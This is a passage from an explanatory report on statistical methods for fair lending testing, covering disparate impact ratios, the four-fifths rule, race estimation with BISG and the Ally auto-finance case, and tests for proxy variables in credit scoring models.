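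The economists conclude that unrecorded risk accounts for at least part of the gap, and the repayment data support this conclusion. The correlations are weaker evidence because discrimination could also produce them. A strict lender denies more applicants whom the automated system would accept, so its underwriters have more chances to treat applicants differently. If a fixed share of those extra denials were discriminatory, stricter lenders would have larger gaps.

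Online lenders had unexplained gaps at least as large as those of traditional lenders, which Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo count as evidence against biased human judgment. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or unverified information, the same reasons that troubled examiners in the Federal Reserve's case study. Minority borrowers reported worse service in a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, so lenders may have given minority applicants less help with their paperwork, although the survey did not include denied applicants.

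The study is good evidence that unequal treatment explained much less of the denial gap in 2018 and 2019 than it had in Boston in 1990, when the unexplained gap was about 8 percentage points. But it does not show that the automated systems were fair. If every lender had followed their recommendations, the Black–white gap in denials would still have been about 9 points. The economists did not try to establish whether all the factors behind those recommendations, or behind lenders' stricter standards, were justified. They suggest that some of the stricter standards may not have been, because the government bore most of the credit risk.

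The price gaps they found were smaller than the earlier study's headline cost might suggest. Black borrowers paid an unexplained 0.01 percentage points more in interest and Hispanic borrowers 0.02 points more, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Their upfront fees were about $40 and $80 higher, respectively.

*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, a short paper using data from Hurtado and Sakong (2024), reports that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer, but that their loans cost almost the same. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost. Lenders that automate more may differ in other ways, so this does not establish that automation caused either difference.

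### Where people still make choices

A regression on race remains useful when employees can depart from the model. *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards* (Skanderson and Ritter, 2014) describes card issuers that automatically approved the strongest applicants and denied the weakest, but left the marginal ones to underwriters. It also lists overrides, requests for reconsideration and manually assigned credit limits as places to look for unequal treatment.

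The examiner should analyze employees' decisions separately from the model's. Suppose employees decide one application in ten and are 10 percentage points less likely to approve a Black applicant than a similar white one. A regression on all the lender's decisions would show an average effect of only about 1 percentage point, because race has no effect on the other nine-tenths.

To study low-side overrides, the examiner can take everyone who scored below the cutoff and use the employee's decision to approve or deny as the outcome, controlling for the score and the reasons for which the lender's policy allows an exception. High-side overrides need a second equation, for applicants who scored above the cutoff. If employees sometimes reach different decisions about applicants with the same score, the logistic regression can now be estimated. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found unexplained gaps in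 both kinds of override. Lenders were more likely to deny minority applicants than white applicants when the automated system had recommended approval, and more likely to approve white applicants than minority applicants when it had not.

When testing prices, the examiner can subtract the formula's rate from the rate the customer paid. Suppose loan officers can offer discounts, and they take an average of 0.20 percentage points off the formula's rate for white borrowers and 0.12 points off for Black borrowers. The 0.08-point difference costs a Black borrower about $16 a month on a 30-year loan of $300,000. The subtraction removes the effect of every credit factor in the formula, however complicated it is, so the examiner needs to control only for legitimate reasons to give a discount. For the same reason, the test cannot detect a problem in the formula itself.

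Regulators never announced how large a gap would concern them, according to *Around the Corner*, a presentation by Courchane and Gailey, two economists who advise lenders. Lenders did not know whether a price difference of 0.05 points was safe, or whether the limit on the odds of denial was 1.2 or 1.5 times those of white applicants.

An examiner can also check whether the system in use follows the lender's documented model. The simplest way is to run past applications through the documented model and compare its decisions with the lender's actual decisions. Suppose the model approves 6,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, but the lender turned down 60 of those white applicants (1 percent) and 40 of those Black applicants (4 percent). A regression can test whether race still predicts these mismatches among applicants with similar scores.

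The mismatches in this example might come from an employee, a data error or another model. A fraud screen that rejected people who had moved recently could produce them, and Courchane and Gailey warn lenders not to hide a credit model inside a fraud model. Once the examiner found the screen and added recent moves to the equation, the race coefficient would fall to zero again. The lender would still have to justify rejecting people because they had moved.

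## How are gaps in a model's approvals measured, and when is a gap too large?

If a lender always follows its model's cutoff, a regression that controls for the score cannot show how the model affects Black applicants as a group. To measure that effect, an analyst compares the groups' scores or approval rates without controlling for credit factors. The practitioners whom Black and colleagues interviewed named the adverse impact ratio, the standardized mean difference and marginal effects as measures of these gaps. Some analysts also use a denial ratio.

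### Four measures and one example

Call the approval rates of Black and white applicants A_B and A_W. Three of the measures compare these rates:

- adverse impact ratio (AIR) = A_B / A_W
- denial ratio = (1 − A_B) / (1 − A_W)
- marginal effect = A_B − A_W

In a regression, the marginal effect of race is the average change in the predicted chance of approval when the analyst switches every applicant's race from white to Black. With no control variables, it is the difference between the two groups' approval rates.

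The standardized mean difference (SMD) uses the scores themselves, so it doesn't depend on a cutoff:

SMD = (average Black score − average white score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed within each group, with an average of 690 for white applicants and 655 for Black applicants, and a standard deviation of 70 for both. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is (655 − 690) / 70 = −0.5. About 31 percent of white applicants score below the average Black applicant.

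A cutoff of 672 is 0.26 standard deviations below the white average and 0.24 above the Black average, so the lender approves about 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants. The table also shows a lenient cutoff and a strict one.

| Cutoff | White approved | Black approved | AIR | Denial ratio | Marginal effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 78% | 0.87 | 2.2 | −12 |
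| 672 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 1.5 | −20 |
| 740 | 24% | 11% | 0.47 | 1.2 | −13 |

The model is the same in every row, but lowering the cutoff from 672 to 600 improves the AIR and worsens the denial ratio. When a lender approves almost everyone, both approval rates are close to 100 percent, so their ratio is close to 1. But the few people it denies come from the bottom of the distribution, where Black applicants are most overrepresented.

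*What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), a guide from the consultancy Charles River Associates, reports that some practitioners look more closely at a model if its AIR is below 0.8 or 0.9, or if its SMD is larger than 0.3. FairPlay, which sells fair lending software, flags a denial ratio above 1.25 and treats this as the counterpart of an AIR of 0.8, because 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. But the two limits coincide only when the lender approves about 56 percent of white applicants. In the example, no cutoff satisfies both limits, because the AIR is at least 0.8 only at cutoffs of 628 or lower, and the denial ratio is at most 1.25 only at cutoffs of 717 or higher.

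The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is a lenient measure for mortgages because most applicants are approved. In the well-known Boston study of 1990 applications, lenders denied 28.1 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10.3 percent of white applicants. The first rate is 2.7 times the second, but the AIR, which compares approval rates, was 71.9 / 89.7 = 0.80, just enough to pass the usual 0.80 threshold.

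Lenders use scores for more than approval. Suppose the lender in the example approves everyone with at least 600 points and gives its best interest rate to those with at least 700. The AIR is 0.87 for approval but 0.59 for the best rate, which 44 percent of white applicants and 26 percent of Black applicants qualify for. Testing only the first cutoff would miss most of the difference in how the lender treats the two groups.

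### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The limit of 0.8 comes from employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Employers had to show that a hiring test was valid if it had an "adverse impact," so the agencies had to define the term. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

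Under the same paragraph, a smaller gap can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms," or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The agencies called the four-fifths ratio a "rule of thumb" and meant it to help them decide which employers to investigate, as Raghavan and Kim (2024) explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. Courts have generally declined to give it more weight than that. A ratio below four-fifths does not always establish the first step of an impact claim, nor does a higher ratio clear the employer.

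The four-fifths rule has no legal standing in lending. The Guidelines apply to employment, and Charles River Associates notes that financial regulators have never set a limit for the AIR or the SMD. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) wrongly attributes the rule to "U.S. fair lending law" and treats any ratio below 0.8 as disparate impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) criticizes computer scientists for mistaking this one piece of the law for the whole doctrine.

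The rule may soon disappear from employment regulation too. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the Guidelines effective January 2027. The employment statute, which allows impact claims, would stay the same.

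### Statistical and practical significance

The AIR does not account for how many people applied. Suppose 20 white and 20 Black people apply, and the lender approves 12 white applicants and 8 Black applicants. The AIR is 8 / 12 = 0.67. If the lender had approved one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the AIR would have been 9 / 11 = 0.82.

A significance test asks how often a gap this large would arise by chance if the two groups really had the same approval rate. With n applicants in each group and an overall approval rate of A, a common version is:

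z = (A_W − A_B) / √(2A(1 − A) / n)

A value above about 1.96 or below about -1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The next table applies the formula to a large gap and a tiny one.

| Applicants in each group | 60% vs. 40% approved (AIR 0.67) | 60% vs. 59% approved (AIR 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | z = 2.8, significant | z = 0.1, not significant |
| 1,000 | z = 8.9, significant | z = 0.5, not significant |
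| 20,000 | z = 40, significant | z = 2.04, significant |

With only 20 applicants in each group, even the large gap gives z = 1.3, which is not significant. With 20,000 in each group, a difference of one percentage point is significant. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of hiring models, relied on the AIR because trivial gaps become statistically significant with thousands of applicants. A large online lender will nearly always have a statistically significant gap, while a small credit union may not have one even if its model excludes most Black applicants.

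Chance also means something different for a model. The model always scores the same file the same way, so only who happened to apply is left to chance. A significant result therefore means that the gap would probably persist among future applicants of the same kind.

A gap has practical significance if it is large enough to matter, and no formula settles whether it is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 and 73 percent. The first fails the four-fifths rule with an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.75, and the second passes with 0.81. But for every thousand Black applicants, the first employer hires 5 fewer than it would at the white hiring rate, while the second hires 170 fewer.

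An analyst should report the marginal effect, or the number of people affected, alongside any ratio, and should report the ratio at every cutoff the lender might plausibly use. Otherwise a lender could choose whichever measure and cutoff made its model look best.

### Easier to run on a model than on a loan officer

All four measures work on any model that produces a score, from a four-line scorecard to hundreds of decision trees, because the analyst doesn't need to examine the formula. Omitted variables, which were a problem for the regressions, aren't a problem here because these measures don't hold anything constant.

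An analyst can also use a model to rescore the same applicants as often as necessary. Rescoring last year's 10,000 applications under a stricter policy takes minutes, whereas a bank could not ask its loan officers to decide them all again. The lender can therefore measure a gap before it makes any loans with the model. Charles River Associates recommends plotting the AIR across the whole range of scores and comparing which applicants two competing models would approve.

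The second comparison guards against a weakness of ratios. Here are three invented models.

| Model | White approved | Black approved | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Alternative 1 | 70% | 44% | 0.63 |
| Alternative 2 | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |

Alternative 1 approves more Black applicants than the current model but has a lower adverse impact ratio (AIR). Alternative 2 reaches the four-fifths threshold only by denying more white applicants, and it approves no additional Black applicants.

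An analyst cannot tell from any of these numbers whether the gap reflects credit risk. Repayment does not enter the calculation, so the AIR at a cutoff of 672 is 0.67 whether Black borrowers default as often as white borrowers with the same score or less often. A lender that approved applicants by lottery would have an AIR close to 1. Coots and colleagues describe the AIR as the most common way to assess algorithmic lending, but consider it limited evidence for this reason.

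### Are they useful as a first screen?

The argument for starting with these measures is that they are easy to calculate and correspond to the first step of an impact claim. They also detect gaps that a regression with full controls conceals. If a lender added the 40-point penalty for Black neighborhoods described earlier, the race coefficient in that regression would stay at zero, but the lender's AIR would drop immediately. Lenders can also use these measures without waiting years to see whether loans succeed or fail, as a test based on repayment requires.

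Black and white applicants differ on average in credit scores and debt, so almost any model that predicts default from credit histories will show a gap in approvals. With enough applicants, the gap will be statistically significant. A screen that flags every significant gap will therefore flag almost every model, and is of little use for identifying models with a larger gap than necessary. An analyst learns more by comparing the size of the gap with that of the lender's previous model, or of another model that predicts about as well.

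Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) object that the emphasis on equal outcomes has drawn attention away from how accurately a model picks out creditworthy applicants in each group. They argue it has also discouraged lenders from trying machine learning and new kinds of data, which might help them find creditworthy people whom traditional scores miss.

The Office of Legal Counsel raises a more basic objection, though about hiring rather than lending. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability will choose requirements by their racial results. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that the city had discriminated by doing so.

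A fixed target could put similar pressure on lenders. Raghavan and Kim describe developers of hiring models who remove inputs and rebuild the model until it passes. But this pressure arises when the number alone decides whether a model is acceptable. Under the three-step test, a lender with an AIR of 0.67 can still justify its model, and the Office of Legal Counsel itself accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. The quota argument is therefore a good reason not to make 0.8 a pass mark, but it doesn't justify leaving the gap unmeasured.

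### Small groups, overlapping groups and people who never applied

A lender may have only a dozen Native American applicants in a year, too few for any of these measures to be reliable. The 1978 Guidelines, reprinted in an earlier version of Watkins and Chen's paper, let employers in this position use evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same test elsewhere. Lenders can do the same, and a model makes this easier because it can score people who applied in other years or to other branches. The less those people resemble the lender's own applicants, the less reliable the result is.

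Combining groups can hide a gap. Suppose 100 people from each of these groups apply:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 66% | 68% |
| Black | 66% | 50% | 58% |
| Both | 68% | 58% | |

The AIR is 0.85 for Black applicants relative to white applicants and for women relative to men, but 0.71 for Black women relative to white men. Splitting the data by both race and sex reveals this gap, but it also creates smaller groups and more chances of a false alarm. With five racial groups and two sexes, there are nine comparisons with white men. If no real gaps existed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 37 percent chance that at least one comparison was significant at the 5 percent level. The groups' interests can also conflict. In *Lessons Learned*, Courchane and Gailey ask what a lender should do if a change to its model helps Hispanic applicants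 but hurts Black applicants.

All the approval measures leave out people who never applied. In the earlier example with a cutoff of 672, the lender would approve 404 of 1,000 potential Black applicants if they all applied. If its advertising or staff discourage the 216 who score below 600, then 784 apply and the approval rate rises from 40 to 52 percent. The AIR rises from 0.67 to 0.86, although the lender approves the same 404 people. Outreach can have the opposite effect, since a lender that invites more people with weak credit to apply will deny more of them. To detect discouragement, an analyst would have to compare the applicants with the people who might have applied, or send testers to ask about a loan.

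## How can lending be tested when the applicants' race is unknown?

An analyst needs to know each applicant's race to compare approval rates by race. Mortgage lenders collect this data under HMDA, but Regulation B generally forbids other lenders to ask about race, which keeps the answers from influencing their decisions. Courchane and Gailey point out that almost all statistical testing outside the mortgage market therefore relies on estimates of race.

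Regulation B makes an exception for self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance with ECOA. The lender may then ask applicants their race if it tells them why it is asking, that they don't have to answer, and that the law forbids it to discriminate on the basis of their answers. Applicants who choose to answer may differ from those who don't, so the results of a self-test can still be misleading.

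### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual way to estimate an applicant's race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers published in 2009 and the CFPB later adopted. It combines census figures on the racial makeup of people with each of 151,671 surnames with census counts of the adults of each race in each neighborhood.

For a person with surname s who lives in neighborhood g, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each race r:

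P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r, s) / P(g | s)

The denominator is the same for every race, so it does not affect their relative sizes. The census does not publish P(g | r, s), which would be, for example, the share of all Black people named Smith who live in one neighborhood. BISG replaces it with P(g | r), the share of all Black adults who live there:

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) · P(g | r)

The analyst calculates this product for each race, then divides each product by the sum of them all so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent. In this invented example, the share of the country's Black population that lives in the neighborhood is six times the share of any other group that lives there.

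| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with this surname | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Relative share of the group living in the neighborhood | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Product | 45 | 300 | 5 |
| Product divided by the total (350) | 13% | 86% | 1% |

The second row differs from the neighborhood's racial makeup, and the difference can matter. Baines and Courchane (2014), in *Fair Lending: Implications for the Indirect Auto Finance Market*, give the example of someone named Johnson in a Washington, DC, census tract where 49 percent of adults are white and 18 percent are Black. Nationally, 62 percent of Johnsons are white and 34 percent are Black. Yet BISG gives this person a 51 percent chance of being Black and a 43 percent chance of being white, because the share of the country's Black adults who live in the tract is more than twice the share of the country's white adults who live there.

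BISG assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to live in a given neighborhood whatever their surname. The estimate would be off if, for example, Black people named Jones were more likely than other Black people to live in one neighborhood. BISG also treats applicants as typical of the adults who share their surname and neighborhood, though people who apply for loans often aren't.

### The Ally Financial case

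Car dealers often arrange loans for their customers and then sell the contracts to a finance company. Ally, one of the largest of these companies, bought contracts from more than 12,000 dealers. Its pricing model set a minimum interest rate, called the buy rate, for each customer. Dealers could raise this rate by up to 2.5 percentage points, or up to 2 points on longer loans and loans to customers with the weakest credit. Ally paid the dealers out of the extra interest.

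In March 2013 the CFPB warned in a bulletin that lenders who allowed such markups risked violating ECOA. It then joined the Justice Department in a case against Ally. The agencies subtracted the buy rate from each customer's actual rate and related the difference to the customer's BISG probabilities, using more than 800,000 contracts. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), the average markup was higher for minority borrowers than for white borrowers by these amounts:

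| Borrowers | Extra markup (percentage points) | Extra interest over the life of the loan | Borrowers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.29 | Over $300 | About 100,000 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 | Over $200 | About 125,000 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.22 | Over $200 | About 10,000 |

Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties, which the CFPB called the federal government's largest settlement over discrimination in car loans. Ally neither admitted nor denied the findings. It said that its process included no information about race and set prices according to creditworthiness (Digital Dealer, *Ally Financial Statement on Auto Financing Consent Orders*, 2013). That fairly described the buy rate, but the case concerned the markup dealers added to it.

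Baines and Courchane criticized the agencies' methods in a report for a lenders' trade association. They pointed out that combining data from dealers with different markups can create a racial gap even if each dealer treats all its customers alike. The same problem arose when the Boston study combined lenders. Their point is a good objection to a claim that dealers treated Black customers differently, but it doesn't rule out disparate impact, because Ally's policy allowed the markups to differ.

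They also analyzed 8.2 million contracts from several finance companies. The estimated Black–white gap in markups was 0.169 points, and it fell to 0.054 when they controlled for broad bands of credit scores. The Hispanic–white gap fell from 0.094 to 0.018, while the Asian–white gap rose slightly. Baines and Courchane argued that the control partly corrected for errors in BISG. But the buy rate already accounts for credit risk. If dealers charged larger markups to customers with weaker credit, the control would hide part of the policy's effect.

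In 2015, Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee published internal CFPB documents and called the bureau's statistical method "prone to significant error," according to Legal Newsline's *U.S. House committee report slams CFPB for campaign against vehicle finance companies*. In January 2016, the committee's chairman demanded that payments from the Ally settlement stop until someone verified that the recipients were eligible, according to Goodwin's *House Republicans Level Another Blow at CFPB's Auto-Lending Policies* (2016).

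BISG is poorly suited to deciding whom to pay. In Baines and Courchane's data, nearly 6 million contracts each had less than a 10 percent chance of belonging to a Black borrower. Those probabilities added up to an estimated 92,636 Black borrowers, but they did not identify which borrowers were Black.

In May 2018 Congress and President Trump used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel agency rules, to repeal the 2013 bulletin. The repeal did not undo the Ally settlement or forbid the use of BISG.

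### How accurate are the estimates?

Analysts can check BISG against mortgage data, which include the race each applicant reported. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) did this for 190,435 applications. In a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one non-Black applicant, the Black applicant had the higher estimated probability of being Black about 95 percent of the time. The correlation between estimated and reported race was 0.70 for Black applicants, compared with 0.58 using only neighborhoods and 0.40 using only surnames. BISG hardly worked for Native Americans, with a correlation of 0.06. Zhang's *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (2018) also found that BISG predicted reported race better than the older methods.

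An analyst can use the estimated probabilities of each race directly or assign each person one race. A common rule is to count people as Black if their estimated probability of being Black is at least 80 percent. Baines and Courchane tested both approaches on about 292,000 mortgage applications. The next table compares their results for Black applicants with the CFPB's. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published counts.

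| | CFPB | Baines and Courchane |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants, as reported | 11,871 | 23,036 |
| Black applicants, by adding up the probabilities | 14,262 | 32,415 |
| Overcount | 20% | 41% |
| Black applicants identified by the 80 percent rule | 39% | 24% |
| People the rule wrongly counted as Black, as a share of all those it counted | 11% | 22% |

The CFPB suggested that the overcount arose because BISG is based on the population at large. About 12 percent of American adults were Black in 2010, but only 6 percent of mortgage applicants were. The two columns also differ, so a lender can't assume another lender's error rates apply to its own customers.

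In Baines and Courchane's data, the 80 percent rule missed 98 percent of Black applicants from census tracts where fewer than 10 percent of people were Black. It also missed a larger share of Black applicants with higher incomes and credit scores. The applicants it identifies as Black are therefore poorer and have weaker credit than Black applicants in general. *STRATA* (2025), which presents another method of estimating race, cites similar evidence from Florida voter records, where BISG often classified minority residents of affluent neighborhoods as white.

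### How errors change the measured gap

Even when the probabilities are accurate, the measured gap can be too large or too small. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two neighborhoods. The first has 900 Black and 100 white applicants, and the second has 100 Black and 900 white. The analyst knows only that each applicant from the first neighborhood has a 90 percent chance of being Black, and each applicant from the second has a 10 percent chance.

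There are three common ways to use these probabilities:

- *Assign one race.* The analyst counts everyone from the first neighborhood as Black and everyone from the second as white.
- *Weight by probability.* Each person from the first neighborhood counts as 0.9 of a Black applicant and 0.1 of a white one.
- *Run a regression on the probability.* The analyst fits a line relating approval to the probability of being Black, then compares its values at 0 and 100 percent.

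The table shows the white–Black gap in approval rates, in percentage points, for two invented lenders. The first lender approves 40 percent of applicants from the first neighborhood and 60 percent from the second, regardless of race. The second approves 40 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants in both neighborhoods.

| What approval depends on | True gap | One race each | Weighted | Regression |
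|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood only | 16 | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| Race only | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 20 |

Assigning each applicant one race exaggerates the gap in the first row because it leaves out the 100 Black applicants from the neighborhood with more approvals. It understates the gap in the second row because the groups labeled Black and white each include applicants of the other race.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when each of the first two methods goes wrong. For weighting, the error in the Black approval rate is:

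error = −(average covariance of B and Y among people with the same estimate) / (Black share of applicants)

B is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise. In the second row of the table, the covariance of B and Y within each neighborhood is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.018. Dividing by the Black share of 0.5 and changing the sign gives an error of 3.6 points, so the estimated Black approval rate is 43.6 percent instead of 40. The estimated white rate is 3.6 points too low for the same reason. In the first row, race makes no difference to approval within a neighborhood, so the covariance is zero and weighting gives the correct rates.

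These differences help explain why studies of real loans have reached opposite conclusions. Baines and Courchane regressed mortgage rates on BISG probabilities and found a Black–white gap of 0.264 percentage points, almost twice the 0.141 points they found with reported race. Mortgage rates depend on credit scores and other things that vary by neighborhood, so the overstatement resembles the one in the first row.

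Weighting produced the opposite error, understating the disparity, in small-business loan applications on Lendio, an online marketplace, from 2017 to 2019. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 points with race estimated from photographs. The estimates from photographs may also have been wrong for some people. In a study of pandemic relief loans to Florida restaurants, Chernenko and Scharfstein likewise concluded that estimated race understates disparities.

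More applicants do not solve the problem. *Principled Frequentist Estimation* notes that estimates from weighting or an 80 percent rule do not necessarily approach the true gap as the sample grows. With a million applicants in each invented neighborhood, weighting would still give 12.8 points in the second row, and the result would look very precise.

### Bounds and better estimates

Kallus, Mao and Zhou proposed reporting the full range of gaps consistent with what the analyst knows. In the second row of the table, the lender approved 420 people from the first neighborhood and 580 from the second. If it approved all 100 white applicants in the first neighborhood and none of the 100 Black applicants in the second, its overall approval rates were 32 percent for Black applicants and 68 percent for white applicants. If it instead approved none of those white applicants and all of those Black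 applicants, the rates were 52 percent for Black applicants and 48 percent for white applicants. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 36 points in favor of white applicants to 4 points in favor of Black applicants.

Such a wide range may be inconclusive, but it shows what the data can establish without further assumptions. The range is narrower when surnames are more informative about race and neighborhoods are smaller.

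A newer method called BIRDiE gives a single estimate by adding an assumption. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that the method assumes surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and place who are alike in the other recorded characteristics. Under that assumption, if people whose surnames are held mostly by Black people are approved less often than neighbors whose surnames are held mostly by white people, the difference must come from race or something that accompanies it. Comparing neighbors avoids mistaking a difference between neighborhoods for a difference between races. The assumption is plausible when a lender ignores names, but it can fail within broad racial groups. For example, the census counts both Vietnamese and Indian Americans as Asian, but they tend to have different surnames and different incomes.

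Another approach is to measure how often the estimate assigns applicants of each race to another, and correct for those errors. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* uses a table of these error rates to work out how mislabeled applicants change a regression's results. *STRATA* points out that a more accurate estimate of race does not by itself correct the measured gap, because the remaining errors can still mix one group's results with another's.

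To correct for the errors, a lender needs to know how common they are among its own applicants. Courchane and Gailey suggest that lenders who also make mortgages compare BISG's estimates with the race their mortgage applicants reported. That is better than using another lender's error rates, though people who apply for a mortgage may differ from those who want a credit card. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) compares BISG with commercial data on about 300 million people, but those data are also inferred.

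### Using estimated race to test a model

BISG works with any underwriting model, because the analyst only has to attach each applicant's estimated race probabilities to the model's scores or decisions. The lender can use these probabilities to calculate an adverse impact ratio (AIR) or a standardized mean difference (SMD) without including them in the model.

BISG's errors are related to income, credit scores and location. Underwriting models use credit scores and often income, and their other inputs can carry information about location. Changing the model can therefore change both the actual gap and the error in measuring it. A lender comparing two models can't assume that the error is the same for both and cancels out.

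The hypothetical lender approves 40 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants in both neighborhoods. Its developers try a new input that identifies applicants who recently moved from expensive areas. The new model approves all 100 white applicants in the mostly Black neighborhood instead of 60, and all its other decisions stay the same.

| Model | Race data | Black approved | White approved | AIR |
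|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Actual | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Current | BISG, weighted | 43.6% | 56.4% | 0.77 |
| New | Actual | 40% | 64% | 0.63 |
| New | BISG, weighted | 47.2% | 56.8% | 0.83 |

The new model approves no additional Black applicants, and the true AIR falls. But the estimated AIR rises enough to pass the four-fifths threshold, because BISG assigns each newly approved applicant a 90 percent probability of being Black.

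A lender can end up with a model that looks better than it is without trying to cheat. Courchane and Gailey note that machine-learning developers often test thousands of models. If a lender chooses the one with the smallest estimated gap, it will tend to favor models whose errors happen to make the gap look small, and the risk grows with the number of models it tries. The risk was much smaller with loan officers, whose decisions a bank could not rerun.

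Trying another version of the race estimate is a useful but limited check. Coots and colleagues weighted the loans in their audit of an online lender by BISG probabilities, then repeated the analysis using each borrower's single most likely race, and got similar results. But both versions rely on the same BISG probabilities, so they can share the same errors. In the invented example, assigning one race to each person would also make the new model look better, raising the AIR from 0.72 to 0.79. A stronger check would be to run the chosen model on applicants who reported their own race and whose data was not used in the search.

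## Can a test show that a model's input is standing in for race?

A gap in approval rates does not show what each input contributes to it. Recent late payments may predict default because people who have paid late once tend to do so again. But an input can also predict default partly because it correlates with belonging to a racial group that has a higher default rate. A lender that uses such a stand-in variable is partly scoring people by race, even if its model has no race field. If the lender chose the input because it stands in for race, that is disparate treatment, so stand-ins still matter to agencies that no longer look for disparate impact.

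### Early guidance on scoring formulas

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (Bulletin 97-24, 1997) told national banks that the agency would accept a scorecard variable that disadvantaged a protected group if the variable was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness." Such a variable needed no further scrutiny, so examiners would not ask whether a less harmful variable predicted repayment as well, although the bulletin listed that question as part of the legal test.

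The OCC was stricter in two situations. It warned banks against using variables that had little influence on the total score but put a protected group at a statistically significant disadvantage. It also told them not to assign applicants to different scorecards based on a close proxy for a protected characteristic. For example, most people whose main language is Spanish are Hispanic, so a bank with a separate scorecard for Spanish speakers could expect an investigation.

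Examiners received less help from their own manual. In the original 1999 appendix, the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA covered credit scoring, but only overrides, denial notices and the use of age. The five agencies rewrote the rules on age in 2004 but still didn't address whether a formula might have a disparate impact. In 2009 they added a one-sentence entry headed "Disparate Impact and Credit Scoring Algorithms." It tells examiners to consult agency staff about "potential disparate treatment issues," apparently confusing the two doctrines. All three versions tell examiners to obtain a list of every variable in each scorecard, but none explains how to judge the variables.

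### Reviewing one variable at a time

A reviewer who follows the 1997 bulletin asks whether each input has a plausible connection to credit. Most reviewers also ask how strongly the input correlates with race.

The first question is easy to answer too generously, because a lender that has seen the result can think of an explanation for almost any input that predicts default. Suppose a lender finds that people who apply after midnight default more often. It could say that they are impulsive, but they might equally be nurses coming off a late shift.

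The second question can be answered with a number, though the number can mislead. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) measured how each of 312 credit characteristics from the credit bureau TransUnion correlated with repayment and with race, sex and age. Almost all were more closely related to repayment than to race. But some characteristics involving department store accounts had correlations above 0.2 with sex and hardly predicted repayment, which is the kind of variable the OCC had warned about.

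The economists then built a scorecard with 19 of the characteristics, none of which had a correlation above 0.1 with race. Correlations with race tend to be small when one group is much smaller than the other. If one person in eight is Black, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a standardized mean difference (SMD) of about 0.3, the size at which some practitioners look more closely at a model. Small differences in the inputs also added up to a large difference in the score. On the finished scorecard, which ranks people from 0 to 100, the average Black person scored 28.3 points below the average white person, even though a reviewer who rejected only inputs with correlations above 0.1 would have approved all 19.

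### Re-estimating the scorecard

An input can be correlated with race without standing in for it, because it may predict default equally well among people of the same race. Holding race constant and seeing whether the input's weight changes is a stronger test than checking for correlation.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white borrowers. Sixty percent of the Black borrowers and 20 percent of the white borrowers have an account with a finance company. The table gives default rates under three assumptions about what the account means.

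| What the account signals | Default rate with an account | Default rate without one | Difference overall | Difference within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only race | 10.5% | 8.0% | 2.5 points | 0 |
| Only credit risk | 12.0% | 6.0% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Some of each | 11.0% | 6.3% | 4.7 points | 3 points |

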